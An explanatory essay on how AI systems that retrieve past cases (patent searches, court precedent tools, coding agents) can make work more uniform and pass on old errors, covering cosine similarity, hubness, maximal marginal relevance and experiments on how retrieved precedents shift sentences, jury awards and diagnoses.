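# How AI retrieval of past cases can make work more alike and pass on old errors

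## How AI systems find and reuse past cases

Many AI systems help with a new task by searching past judgments, designs, diagnoses or pieces of code for the closest matches. They then either show the matches to a person or pass them to a language model as a starting point. Patent offices, courts and programmers use such systems. The program usually counted as the first of these dates from 1983.

Suppose a council officer has to decide whether a café may put twelve tables on the pavement. Her software shows her three similar past applications. The council refused two and approved the third, whose plan included a wheelchair ramp. Each of these records is a case. A case describes a past problem, what someone decided or built, and, if recorded, how it turned out. An archive is the stored collection of cases, and retrieval is finding the closest matches in it. A precedent is a case that guides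 new work, whether or not the law obliges anyone to follow it.

Seeing how colleagues handled the same problem may help the officer treat the café more fairly. But she may also lean toward refusal more than the two old refusals justify, for example if those pavements were narrower. Café owners who see the approved plan may copy it, until terraces all over town look alike. If the approved ramp was too steep and nobody noticed, the copies will be too steep as well. We can therefore ask whether the practice pulls reviewers toward past outcomes, whether it narrows the range of designs, and whether it spreads undetected flaws. Each effect can occur without the others. A town full of identical terraces might not have a single bad ramp, and an officer can lean too heavily on an old decision that happened to be right.

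### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Researchers call the full procedure case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided it into four steps, which recent work on AI agents still uses. For example, CHEF, a 1980s recipe program that Kolodner describes in *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning* (1992), had to produce a beef and broccoli dish but had no recipe for one.

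The program first retrieves stored cases that share features with the new problem and selects the best match, here a recipe for chicken and snow peas. It then reuses that recipe, changing whatever does not fit. It replaces the chicken with beef and the snow peas with broccoli, drops the instruction to debone the meat because the beef has no bone, and changes the cooking time because broccoli takes longer.

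Revising means testing the new recipe, either by cooking it or by showing it to someone who can judge it, and fixing what fails. If the broccoli comes out soggy, somebody has to work out why. Retaining means storing the new recipe under labels that will bring it up when it is relevant, ideally with a note about the soggy broccoli.

Reusing a past case saves effort mostly because the reasoner can skip questions that the old case already settled. Kolodner gives the example of a host who adapts an old dinner menu for new guests. The host does not consider whether the main dish goes with the side dishes, or whether the meal is cheap and easy to make, because the old menu already settled these questions. She corrects only the parts that clash with the new guest list. This is also an obvious way to pass on a latent flaw, meaning a fault that nobody had noticed when the case was reused. Because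 the reasoner attends to the parts that visibly do not fit, a fault in a part that seems to fit gets no attention until the revise step, if anyone carries that step out.

### Turning similarity into a number

A computer needs a measure of similarity to pick the nearest case. Early programs relied on labels that their builders chose by hand, which was hard because the features that matter are not always obvious. Kolodner points out that football and chess share almost no surface features, yet a player who knows how to set up a double threat in one could use the idea in the other. Similarly, the ratio of defenders to attackers matters more for predicting who will win a battle than either number alone.

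Present systems mostly use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, an image or a piece of code, and a trained model produces it in such a way that similar items get similar lists. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything a person could name. The usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

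The top line is the dot product, found by multiplying each number in A by the number in the same position in B and adding up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If one pictures each list as an arrow, the formula measures how nearly the arrows point the same way. It gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

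Suppose the new café application has the embedding (2, 1, 0), though a real embedding would have far more numbers. An old application at (4, 2, 0) scores 1 because its arrow points the same way, even though it is longer. One at (1, 2, 0) scores 0.8, and one at (0, 0, 3) scores 0. The software sorts the archive by this score and shows the top few.

The model that produces the embeddings often learns what counts as similar from earlier human choices. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) said in a 2022 notice that it trained its "More Like This" search feature on citations by patent examiners around the world, classifications, applications and similarity ratings by people. A document then scores as similar partly because it resembles what past examiners chose to cite. Those citations seem a sensible thing to learn from, but they allow old judgments to affect a search before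 anyone has opened an old case. The score also comes without a reason, and a high score does not guarantee that the cases agree on the point that matters.

### What happens to the cases once found

The simplest systems only show past cases to a person. Kolodner called these retrieval-only systems. One of her examples, the Battle Planner, let a student commander propose a plan and then returned the best-matching past battles in which someone had tried something similar, sorted into successes and failures. The student could alter a detail of the situation and see how the numbers of wins and losses changed. The student made all the judgments, knowing which cases had ended badly.

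In a second arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the archive and adds the passages it finds to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from both. South Korea began a trial of such an assistant for all its civil servants on July 14, 2026, to help them review statutes and precedents, according to a newsletter from the law firm Shin & Kim, *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시* (2026). Officials are to treat its answers as material for an interim review, not as a final legal judgment. An official may read only the finished answer, so a misleading precedent can shape its wording without the official seeing the case or having a chance to question it.

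The third arrangement is an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and looks things up as it goes. A coding agent asked to add a payment page will typically open the existing code, find a similar page and follow its pattern. Other agents consult a record of their own earlier attempts. *Memento* (2025) describes one such agent mathematically. At each step, the agent is in a situation s and picks a past case c from its memory M with probability μ(c | s, M). The language model then takes an action a with probability p(a | s, c). The environment returns a reward r, a score for how well the action went, and the agent adds the situation, action and reward to M. The language model is not retrained, so what the agent learns from experience can affect its next action only through the choice of c.

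Agents differ in what they keep from past cases. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) observes that most existing work places old cases in the prompt as examples, and proposes extracting general lessons from them instead. This could leave out some old mistakes, because a lesson omits the incidental details of the old solution, but it could also spread errors further, because a wrong lesson applies to far more tasks than a single wrong example does.

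### Sameness without any retrieval

A language model can also make work more alike without retrieving past cases. Two programmers at different companies who ask the same model for a login page may well get similar pages, because both reflect the same training data.

The notation from *Memento* helps separate the influence of retrieval from that of the model's trained-in habits. Retrieval works through the memory M and the selection rule μ. Trained-in habits are part of p, the language model's own tendency to choose certain actions, and would remain even if M were empty. A fair test of retrieval therefore gives the same model the same tasks with and without the archive, or with different archives. An experiment that compares people using an AI assistant with people working alone measures something broader, and its result may have nothing to do with past cases.

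Errors from an archive and errors from a model's training also need different repairs. Someone can delete or correct a faulty case in an archive so that the next search doesn't return the error, though copies already made from it may remain. A habit from training has no single record to delete. Retrieval can also make work less alike, since two firms that connect the same model to very different archives should get more varied results than if both used the model alone.

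In practice, training and retrieval overlap. The search depends on a trained embedding model, as the patent example showed. The *Quality Report 2025* of the European Patent Office (EPO) describes a Legal Interactive Platform whose language models the office trained on its own legal documents. The platform also links each answer to source texts. A reader could not easily tell whether the training or the source texts had shaped a given sentence in an answer.

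### Kolodner's case for such aids, and her warnings

Kolodner, who had built that first program in 1983, argued for machine retrieval because people reason readily from examples but do not always remember the right ones, especially if they are novices. A doctor, for example, cannot study every combination of disorders in advance. Once she has worked out an unusual one, it makes sense to store the answer in a computer so that she can find it again. People would still make the hard decisions.

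Her other main argument is that people can use records of past failures to recognize when the same thing is about to go wrong again. The clearest working example in her paper is CLAVIER, which Lockheed used to arrange composite parts in a curing oven. Nobody had a full theory of which layouts worked. The specialist in charge kept a card file of his attempts, good and bad, and the program built on that file placed parts as well as he did. It could stand in for him when he was away, though nothing in her account suggests it could do better.

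The evidence for speed comes from CASEY, a 1980s program for diagnosing heart failure, which ran about a hundred times faster on problems it had met before. That figure measures one program's computing time, so it is weak evidence that a human reviewer would decide faster, let alone better. The argument about learning from failure holds, as Kolodner herself states, only if the archive contains failed attempts as well as successes. Many archives leave out failures or don't mark them. Patent documents don't record whether the invention later worked, and court judgments, appeals aside, seldom record what came of the decision.

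She also briefly named the dangers. A reasoner might use old cases "blindly", without checking that they hold in the new situation, or might be biased too much by them. People also often recall the wrong cases. Elsewhere in the paper, she reported the criticism that people tend to assume an old answer is right without justifying it again, and she proposed teaching them to justify it. She gave no measurements of these effects in working systems, and she was optimistic that designers could build programs that avoid them.

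A good search tool helps people who would otherwise forget past cases. By itself it does nothing to reduce blind reuse or bias, and it could make both worse, because a case at the top of a ranked list may look more authoritative than one that a person half remembers and has to find.

### Past cases on official desks

Patent examiners probably use the best-documented systems of this kind. They have to search the prior art, meaning everything already published, to judge whether an invention is new. Since September 2022, an AI tool called Similarity Search has been available to American examiners of utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers how a thing works. The US Patent and Trademark Office said at the launch that examiners could decide whether to apply the results.

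*Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memo to all examiners dated October 24, 2025, requires them to run the search, which was previously optional, for every utility and plant application. The examiner chooses text from the application, and trained models return a list of similar American and foreign documents. She can emphasize particular sentences or classification symbols to steer the result. She must also record the search in the file, and the printed history lists the query with every document it retrieved. The memo does not require her to rely on any of these documents, but the record is still valuable because it would let someone check years later what the search had shown her.

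At the European Patent Office, a tool called PreSearch looks for potentially relevant documents before the examiner begins a full search. The office's collection had grown to 376 million documents by the end of 2025. In *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*, Aledo Lopez, the office's chief operating officer, explains that the tool combines results based on citations by applicants and other offices, distinctive words, and embeddings into one ranked list. The office machine-translates documents into English before computing the embeddings, so that differences in language are not mistaken for differences in technology. Aledo Lopez stresses that examiners decide which documents count and expects search reports to become more consistent, though this forecast comes from the organization that built the tool.

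Courts use similar past cases to help decide new ones, whereas in a patent office a close match counts against the application. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the STJ, has 33 justices and received 508,666 cases in 2025, according to its *Relatório do Presidente* (2026). According to the law firm BMA, one of the court's tools, Sócrates, compares filings with the court's case law to identify precedents that apply. Minutes of the court's technology committee from January 2026, published by the STJ (2026), record a plan to improve automatic suggestions to the justices' offices by enlarging a document base to about 30 million items. The court exists to make federal law mean the same thing throughout Brazil, so it wants past outcomes to have some influence on new decisions. The concern is that they will have more influence than the similarity between the cases justifies.

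## What a similarity search shows and what it leaves out

An officer with thousands of old files will read only the few that her search tool ranks highest. If those few are nearly identical, or resemble her problem in ways that don't matter, her view of past cases has narrowed before she reacts to any of them.

### Surface likeness and relevant likeness

This can happen even when every record in the archive is accurate. Kolodner's point about the ratio of forces in a battle illustrates this. Suppose a commander has 2,000 defenders against 6,000 attackers, and the archive holds two battles. In the small one, 2,100 defenders held out against 2,500 attackers. In the large one, 20,000 defenders lost to 60,000 attackers. A search that compares troop numbers returns the small battle, a successful defence, because its figures are far closer to the commander's. But the large battle has exactly his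 ratio of three attackers to each defender.

The record states troop numbers directly, which makes them surface features, while the ratio is a derived feature that has to be worked out. Kolodner saw the same problem in medicine, where the likely disorders are often a better basis for comparing two patients than their symptoms. Working out every feature that might matter would take too much work, and she left open how a program should choose.

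Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, cite ample evidence that people recall earlier cases mostly by surface resemblance, although they find the deeper comparison easy once someone gives them the right case. A computer search by surface likeness has the same weakness, so it does little to help people find cases with deeper similarities. The review also treats similarity as only a stand-in for usefulness. It discusses work by Smyth and Keane in which the most similar case was sometimes impossible to adapt to the new problem, and checking for this during the search led to fewer failures.

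Embeddings capture more than shared words, but they can still blur distinctions that matter to a specialist. *HypRAG* (2026) used the titles of 300 medical articles as queries to find each article's abstract among others on broader, neighbouring and unrelated topics. A conventional embedding model ranked the right abstract first for 81% of the titles. It ranked one on a neighbouring topic first for 7%, and one on a broader topic first for another 7%. The team's own model, whose embeddings lie in a curved space suited to hierarchies, ranked the right abstract first for 96.3%. Both models are small and the team designed the test around its model's strength, so 81% may understate what larger systems achieve. Such errors still matter when searching past cases, because a ruling on the right subject at the wrong level of generality is easy to mistake for a good precedent.

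### Near-copies at the top of the list

The closest possible match to a query is an exact copy, which adds nothing new. *What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool for British judges that had this problem. The team split about 4,000 judgments of the UK Supreme Court and Upper Tribunal into sentences. When a judge presses a key, the tool takes the last 100 characters of her draft and lists the most similar sentences from past judgments, without writing any text of its own.

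The team built four versions, tested each on eight texts, and graded ten suggestions per text on whether they offered a real legal analogy. A legal expert then corrected the grades. Suggestions with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more often repeated the input sentence almost word for word, and many of the highest-scoring suggestions got the lowest grades for analogy. The expert ranked the version with the highest average similarity only second.

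A near-copy may come from the judge's own earlier writing or from a case she already has in hand, and according to the paper, she could mistake it for independent support. A list of near-copies could also make the courts look unanimous when the tool has found only one comparable example. The paper includes the caveat that repetition carries some information in common law, because a much-quoted passage gains authority. But ten judges quoting one sentence provide weaker support than ten judges reaching the same conclusion through their own reasoning. It is unknown whether judges would be misled, because the paper describes its user study, with judges and law clerks, only as a plan.

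Search results also waste space when they are near-copies of each other rather than of the query. In *Case-Based Recommendation*, Smyth gives the example of a customer searching for a two-week holiday in the sun. The best match is an apartment in a Spanish complex, and the next three are apartments in the same complex. If the customer dislikes that complex, none of the four results is a useful alternative.

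*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia articles. One question needed the articles on King George V and the 1925 Birthday Honours, a British honours list. The search, which had room for five results, returned the honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927 but not the article on George V.

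They also measured how many effectively distinct documents a list contains. The number runs from 1, when every result is a copy of the same document, to the length of the list, when the results have nothing in common. Ordinary lists of five averaged about 3.1. The team then added copies of documents, with their sentences shuffled, to the search collection. At the heaviest setting, the average fell to about 1.2, so five results carried little more information than one. The share of needed articles in the top five fell from 78.7% to 52.6%. The test was deliberately harsh, since half the copies were of needed articles. When the team instead cut the documents into overlapping passages, as working systems often do, that share fell by at most 4 percentage points.

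### Cases that turn up for everything

Some cases come up for a great many unrelated queries. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, called this hubness and traced it to the geometry of long lists of numbers. They generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each one was among the five nearest neighbours of another. The average count is always five, because every point has five nearest neighbours. Most counts stayed fairly close to five when each point had three numbers, but with 100 numbers per point, a few points, called hubs, had far higher counts than the rest. Because the average is fixed, other points had lower counts, and those with counts at or near zero are called antihubs. The researchers found a similar imbalance in most of 50 real data sets, some of them collections of text.

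A hub tends to lie near the middle of the data, where it is moderately close to everything. In the council's archive, a hub might be a long application that mentions tables, heaters, music, awnings and bins. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that in retrieval-augmented generation, hubs can bring irrelevant material into the answers to many unrelated questions.

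*HypRAG* reports a test on ordinary text that ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and kept the top ten results for each. With a conventional embedding model, 74.3% of the passages never appeared in any list. The lists had only 69,800 places in total, so at least 30% of the passages had to be left out, and random selection would have left out about half. Some of the rest may be passages on topics that no query covered. But the paper's own model lowered the figure to 61.6% with the same queries and passages, so the choice of embedding model also affects how much of an archive people see.

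Near-copies reduce the variety in one person's list, but a hub can make many people's lists alike, so a hundred officers with different applications might all get the same past case. According to Radovanović and colleagues, hubness does not occur if a search returns everything within a fixed distance of the query instead of a fixed number of results. But some queries would then return nothing and others hundreds of cases.

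### What nobody stored

Even a perfect search cannot find information that is missing from the archive. Suppose the council approved ten terraces with the same awning, and four of the awnings later collapsed. If the archive records only the decisions, the search returns ten approvals, and the awning looks safer to the officer with each one they read.

Kolodner's account of the recipe program CHEF shows what a system needs in order to retrieve such failures. CHEF once adapted a vanilla soufflé recipe to make a strawberry soufflé, which did not rise. It attributed the failure to the extra liquid from the strawberries and stored the case under soufflés with fruit. The next time it had to make a fruit soufflé, it retrieved the failure before planning began, along with a fix, pouring off the liquid. This worked because CHEF received feedback on how the dish turned out and stored the failure where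 a later search would find it. Without such feedback, Kolodner wrote, a reasoner might get faster but would repeat its mistakes.

Later corrections matter as well. In another of Kolodner's examples, a psychiatrist diagnosed major depression and only afterwards realized that the patient's unexplained physical complaints pointed to a further disorder. Remembering this helped him with a similar patient, whereas remembering only the original diagnosis would have led him to repeat the mistake. Rejected options are probably recorded even less often, since an approved plan rarely shows the layouts the architect gave up or explains why. Kolodner argued for recording failures but did not measure how often archives lack them.

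### Maximal marginal relevance

The standard remedy for near-copies is a ranking method called maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998. It builds the list one case at a time and marks down any candidate that resembles a case already on it. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) gives the formula. With the usual symbol λ, the next case is the one with the highest value of

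score(i) = λ × r(i) − (1 − λ) × max cos(i, j)

Here r(i) is the similarity of case i to the query, and the last term is the cosine similarity between case i and the listed case j most similar to it. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and at 1 only similarity to the query counts.

Suppose the officer's tool can show three of five old applications, and λ is 0.7. In case A, the council refused a café's tables because they left too narrow a path. Case B is the café's second application, identical except for a wider path, and the council approved it. Case C is the renewal of that permit. Case D is a bakery with a wheelchair ramp, and case E is a pub on a square.

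| Case | Similarity to new application | Similarity to A | Similarity to D | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | – | – | already listed | already listed |
| B | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.50 | – | 0.368 | already listed |
| E | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.355 | 0.346 |

A takes first place because it is closest to the new application. For second place, B scores 0.7 × 0.79 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.259, while D scores higher, at 0.7 × 0.74 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.368. For third place, E's penalty is based on its similarity to D, 0.48, which is higher than its similarity to A. E still scores highest, so the officer sees A, D and E instead of the A, B and C that a plain search would have shown. The average similarity to the new application falls only from 0.79 to 0.75, while the average similarity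 among the three listed cases falls from 0.97 to 0.48. With λ at 0.9, B would take third place instead of E.

In this example, MMR drops B because the formula does not include outcomes. But B may be the most useful case in the archive, because it differs from A only in the width of the path and led to the opposite decision. MMR also does not help much against hubs, since it always keeps the top match and compares cases only within a single list.

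### What diversity costs

In 2001, Smyth and McClave proposed a method similar to MMR. It takes a somewhat larger set of the most similar cases, then picks from it one at a time, scoring each case by its similarity to the query multiplied by its average difference from the cases already chosen. For the top three results of a holiday recommender, Smyth reports 50% more diversity for a loss of less than 10% in similarity. Smyth's (2007) patent on the method, *System and method for retreiving database items with increased diversity*, reports that in lists of five, average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.753 and diversity rose from 0.289 to 0.375. The method needed 10 results to reach a diversity of 0.4, while a plain search needed 46.

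These figures don't measure whether anyone found a better holiday, though the trade-off looks good. Recent studies have tested whether the list helps to answer a question, and their results conflict. *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming* (2026) found that its own diversity method improved answers consistently but modestly. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that MMR consistently made rankings worse in specialized collections.

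Brouillette and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how many near-copies are among the documents the search chooses from. When there were few, MMR at λ = 0.7 lowered the share of needed articles in the top five from 78.7% to 72.8%, because it replaced relevant articles with less relevant ones. In the heavily duplicated test, it raised the share from 52.6% to 74.6%. MMR began to help at a surprisingly low level of duplication, somewhere between about 6 and 15 near-identical pairs out of the 4,950 possible among 100 candidate documents.

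They therefore propose using MMR only when a plain search returns fewer effectively distinct documents than the question requires. This rule captured 91% of the gain from choosing the best method separately for each level of duplication. It probably matters for archives of precedents, because earlier work they cite found far more duplication in legal and patent collections than in the usual test sets. But applying the rule requires knowing how many pieces of evidence a question needs. That number was two in most of their tests, whereas an officer judging a terrace can hardly know in advance how many different precedents she should see. They also limit their conclusions to systems in which variety is only a means to a correct answer. A designer looking for alternatives may want variety for its own sake and accept less similar cases to get it.

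Selecting cases by outcome may work better for reviewers. HYPO, an early legal program that Kolodner describes, picked the closest cases on each side of an argument and used the opposing ones to build counterarguments. The same approach would put the café's refused application next to its approved one, if the council had kept both.

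## How similar cases shift a reviewer's judgment

HYPO looked for precedents on both sides of an argument, but an ordinary similarity search ignores outcomes, so its results may favor one side by chance. Suppose the café officer gets five refusals and one approval, when six other equally relevant cases would have included three of each. An experimenter could test whether the first list makes officers stricter by giving many of them the same application and varying only the past cases.

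### Sentencing from a skewed list

*Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on prison sentences in China. Earlier judgments do not bind Chinese judges, but according to the paper, the Supreme People's Court requires judges to submit similar cases from a retrieval system before they decide. The researchers recruited 94 current or incoming graduate students of criminal law, most of whom had passed the national judicial exam. They dropped five who finished in under half an hour, because a pilot study had suggested that nobody could do the tasks seriously that quickly.

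Each participant sentenced the same four defendants, one each for injury, robbery, rape and murder. The instructions named the crime and the relevant law, so participants decided only the sentence. Each defendant came with a list of six past cases. The researchers took the 30 cases most similar to the defendant's from a research collection, sorted them by severity and divided them into thirds. A balanced list had two cases from each third. A light list had three from the lightest third and three from the middle, and a harsh list had three from the middle and three from the harshest third. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a type of list for each crime, so the same person might see a harsh list for the robbery and a light one for the murder.

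| Crime | Mean sentence with light list (months) | With balanced list | With harsh list | Sentence the court had imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 42 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 39 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 156 |

Harsh lists led to significantly longer sentences than balanced lists for robbery, rape and murder. In the robbery case the gap was more than a year, which is large given that the two lists differ by only two cases out of six. The harsh list replaces two lenient cases with one middling and one severe case.

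Light lists had no significant effect compared with balanced lists for any of the crimes. Lenient precedents may still have some influence, because each group had only about 30 people and the robbery and rape sentences dropped by three or four months.

In the injury case, no two groups differed significantly, but ten participants unexpectedly chose supervision or detention, the mildest penalties available, instead of prison. Six of them had seen the harsh list, four the balanced one and none the light one. In interviews, all ten said that the past cases had influenced them. Some had noticed similar circumstances that seemed to call for a milder penalty. Others thought this defendant deserved less because the people in the past cases had done something much worse and had still gone to prison for less than a year. A severe precedent can therefore make a new case look mild. Ten people are too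 few to tell how often this happens, but their responses show that a skewed list doesn't push every reader in the same direction.

The team compared three pairs of groups for each of four crimes and did not correct for running twelve tests. Under the simplest correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by twelve, only the robbery gap between the harsh and light lists would remain significant. Still, six of the twelve comparisons had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, and in all six the harsher list went with the longer sentence. The direction of the effect is therefore believable, but its size for any one crime is uncertain.

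Wang and colleagues also note that most law students have no practice or standard training in sentencing. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of robbers has her own sense of the usual penalty, so past cases might sway her less. The experiment compared one list of past cases with another and had no group that worked without them, so it cannot show whether seeing precedents made the sentences better or worse than reading the law alone would have.

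The experiment also doesn't show that the harsh-list sentences were wrong. For three of the four crimes, they were closer to the real court's sentence than the balanced-list sentences were. One court's decision is a poor standard, especially as the researchers chose these crimes because the law allows a wide range of penalties. But without a better standard, the experiment shows only that the lists influenced the sentences, not whether that influence was harmful.

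### Anchoring or reasonable use of evidence

Anchoring occurs when a value or answer someone has already seen influences a later judgment more than its information justifies. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 guessed 25%, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45%. As far as the participants knew, the number was random and had nothing to do with Africa, so any influence it had was a mistake.

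A past case usually contains information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of someone bidding on a four-bedroom house who starts from the price of the three-bedroom house next door. This is a sensible start, and the bidder goes wrong only by adjusting too little for the extra bedroom.

His target is a pair of 2022 experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. These workers saw a computer's prediction, not past cases. The researchers told them that the computer was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, but its accuracy was only about 60% in the main part of the second experiment. When the computer was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than people working alone, which Rastogi and colleagues attributed to anchoring bias.

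Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the computer's predictions, because they had been told, and had seen, that most were right. When the computer was right, they did much better than people working alone, and over all the trials the groups performed about equally. To avoid the losses from wrong predictions, the workers would have had to ignore the computer altogether and give up the gains too. Every change that made them less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones.

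This argument applies to the sentencing experiment too. Participants received cases that a retrieval system had apparently found relevant. If most of the robbers in those cases had received long prison sentences, participants could reasonably infer that courts treat such robberies severely. Most participants reported high confidence in their sentences, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that they had not noticed that someone had skewed the sample. If so, they could hardly have corrected for it.

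The robber serves the same extra year whether reviewers gave precedents too much weight or sensibly weighed a list that misrepresented the archive, but the two problems need different repairs. If reviewers rely too much on precedents, training or a different procedure might help. If the list is misleading, training reviewers to resist it would make them worse at using good lists. It would be better to fix the search, or to show the distribution of sentences across the whole archive next to the six cases.

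Separating the two requires a measure of how far people move. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe the most common one, the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it. Suppose the officer first estimates from a plan that there is room for 10 tables, the average in similar past cases is 6, and she settles on 8. Her weight is (8 − 10) / (6 − 10) = 0.5.

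According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move on average only about 30% of the way toward advice, whereas 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate. Half is a rule of thumb that suits two equally reliable sources. If both estimates are independent and right on average, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

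best w = e² / (e² + d²)

where e is the typical error of the person's own estimate and d is the typical error of the advice. If the officer is usually off by 2 tables and the average of past cases is off by 4, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2. She should have allowed about nine tables, and anchoring cost the café one. If the errors were the other way round, the best weight would be 0.8, and by settling on 8 she would have relied on the precedents too little. The same behaviour can thus be too much deference or too little, depending on how reliable the past cases are as a guide.

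Collins believes that too little deference is the more common problem. He cites a 2024 review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. He thinks one reason is that people adjust good predictions too much. This may well be true of statistical predictions, whose accuracy researchers can measure. It is harder to apply to an archive of past sentencing decisions or permits, since few archives include a measure of how well old decisions predict the right answer in a new case. The cases may also be near-copies of each other, and six near-copies deserve little more weight than one.

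A proper test for anchoring would show people past cases they know are irrelevant, such as sentences a computer has drawn at random from unrelated crimes. Such cases deserve no weight, so any movement toward them would be anchoring, as with the wheel. Another version could use the harsh lists but tell half the participants that the selection favoured severe cases. If those participants' sentences still rose as much as everyone else's, they would be failing to use this information. In either version, participants should write down a sentence before they see the cases, and another group should see no cases.

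### What earlier awards do to jurors

A reviewer who gives precedents too much weight may still decide better than she would have without them. This is most likely when there is little else to go on. American juries get almost no guidance on how much to award for pain and suffering, or in punitive damages against a company, and their awards are hard to predict. In a 2001 ruling, Judge Richard Posner recommended telling whoever sets the award how much earlier plaintiffs had received in similar cases, as English courts routinely do. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld had already objected in 1995 that if earlier awards were arbitrary, basing new ones on them would treat like cases alike only in that all the awards would be inappropriate.

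Bavli and Mozer (2019), in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, tested the idea in a randomized trial with 5,458 people recruited online in the United States. Some read about Emma, a 29-year-old mother dying of cancer because a company had dumped waste into a river. Others read about Andrew, who had suffered brain damage in a crash after a carmaker concealed a defect in its airbags. A control group saw only the facts and the usual jury instructions. Everyone else also saw what juries had awarded in similar earlier cases, presented as a list of five sums, a range or an average. Their instructions said they could ignore this information.

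Participants saw sums of money without the facts behind them. The researchers made up these sums instead of retrieving them from an archive, which let them control how misleading the sums were. They first asked 400 other people to set awards without guidance. The fair version centred on the median of these awards, $2 million for Emma and $1 million for Andrew. The skewed version centred on half the median for Emma and a tenth of the median for Andrew, as if a court had picked the wrong comparison cases. In a second trial with 2,521 people, the skewed sums were about three times too high.

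The researchers defined the correct award as the typical award without guidance and measured error as the average squared distance from it. This error grows when awards are more scattered or when they shift together above or below the correct award. In their example, the correct award is $100,000. Four juries that award between $90,000 and $100,000 have a smaller error than four that award $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000, even though only the second set averages $100,000.

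In the first trial, guidance reduced the error in every version, including the skewed ones. For Andrew's punitive damages, it also narrowed the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the awards, whether or not the sums were skewed. In the second trial, the error also fell in every version, though two of the reductions were not statistically significant. It made little difference whether people saw a list, a range or an average. Bavli and Mozer conclude that any distortion in the size of awards was small compared with the reduction in scatter.

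This is good evidence that precedents can help even when someone has chosen them badly, but it comes from a setting with extreme disagreement. The control groups' typical miss (the square root of their error) was about $12 million for Andrew and $22 million for Emma, even after the researchers had capped the largest awards. Almost any shared reference point would help people who disagree that much. The benefit does not depend on a few absurd answers, since it remained when the researchers capped awards at $5 million for Andrew and $10 million for Emma, and when they measured plain distances instead of squared ones. Still, prison sentences vary far less, because the law sets a range. With less variation to remove, a shift of the size Wang and colleagues found could easily do more harm than good.

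The trial also doesn't address Geistfeld's objection. It defines the correct award as what people typically give without guidance, so no result could show that juries as a whole award too little. Bavli and Mozer accept that real awards are unlikely to be free of bias, and argue that their definition makes the test stricter because it counts every shift as harmful. That is fair for shifts away from a sound starting point, but guidance could also preserve an unsound one, and an error that all juries share will not average out over many cases.

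The type of number may also matter. In a 1997 experiment by Saks and colleagues, examples of earlier awards reduced variation with little or no distortion. Telling people about a legal maximum worked poorly and sometimes made awards larger and more varied. Perhaps people take a maximum as a hint about what the worst injuries are worth, whereas they learn what is typical from examples.

### Similar images in diagnosis

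Medical experiments have the advantage that researchers usually know the right answer. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 raters from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to choose among seven possible diagnoses for pigmented skin lesions shown in photographs. The raters judged the images in batches of 28, assessing each image first alone and then with one kind of help.

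Raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw a neural network's probabilities for each diagnosis. It did not improve when they saw similar photographs with known diagnoses, which the same network had picked by cosine similarity. Raters took 16.5 seconds on average with the photographs, compared with 5.6 seconds without help and 4.6 with the probabilities. They enlarged fewer and fewer photographs as they went on, which suggests that they had stopped finding them useful.

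Similar cases might still help doctors if they were retrieved in another way, as Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge. Both kinds of help came from the same network, so the display probably explains much of the difference in their effects. The screen always showed the four closest photographs for each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in all, so the rater had to compare the pictures herself. An ordinary search would have returned the closest photographs regardless of diagnosis, and if most of them had been melanomas, she would have had a strong hint.

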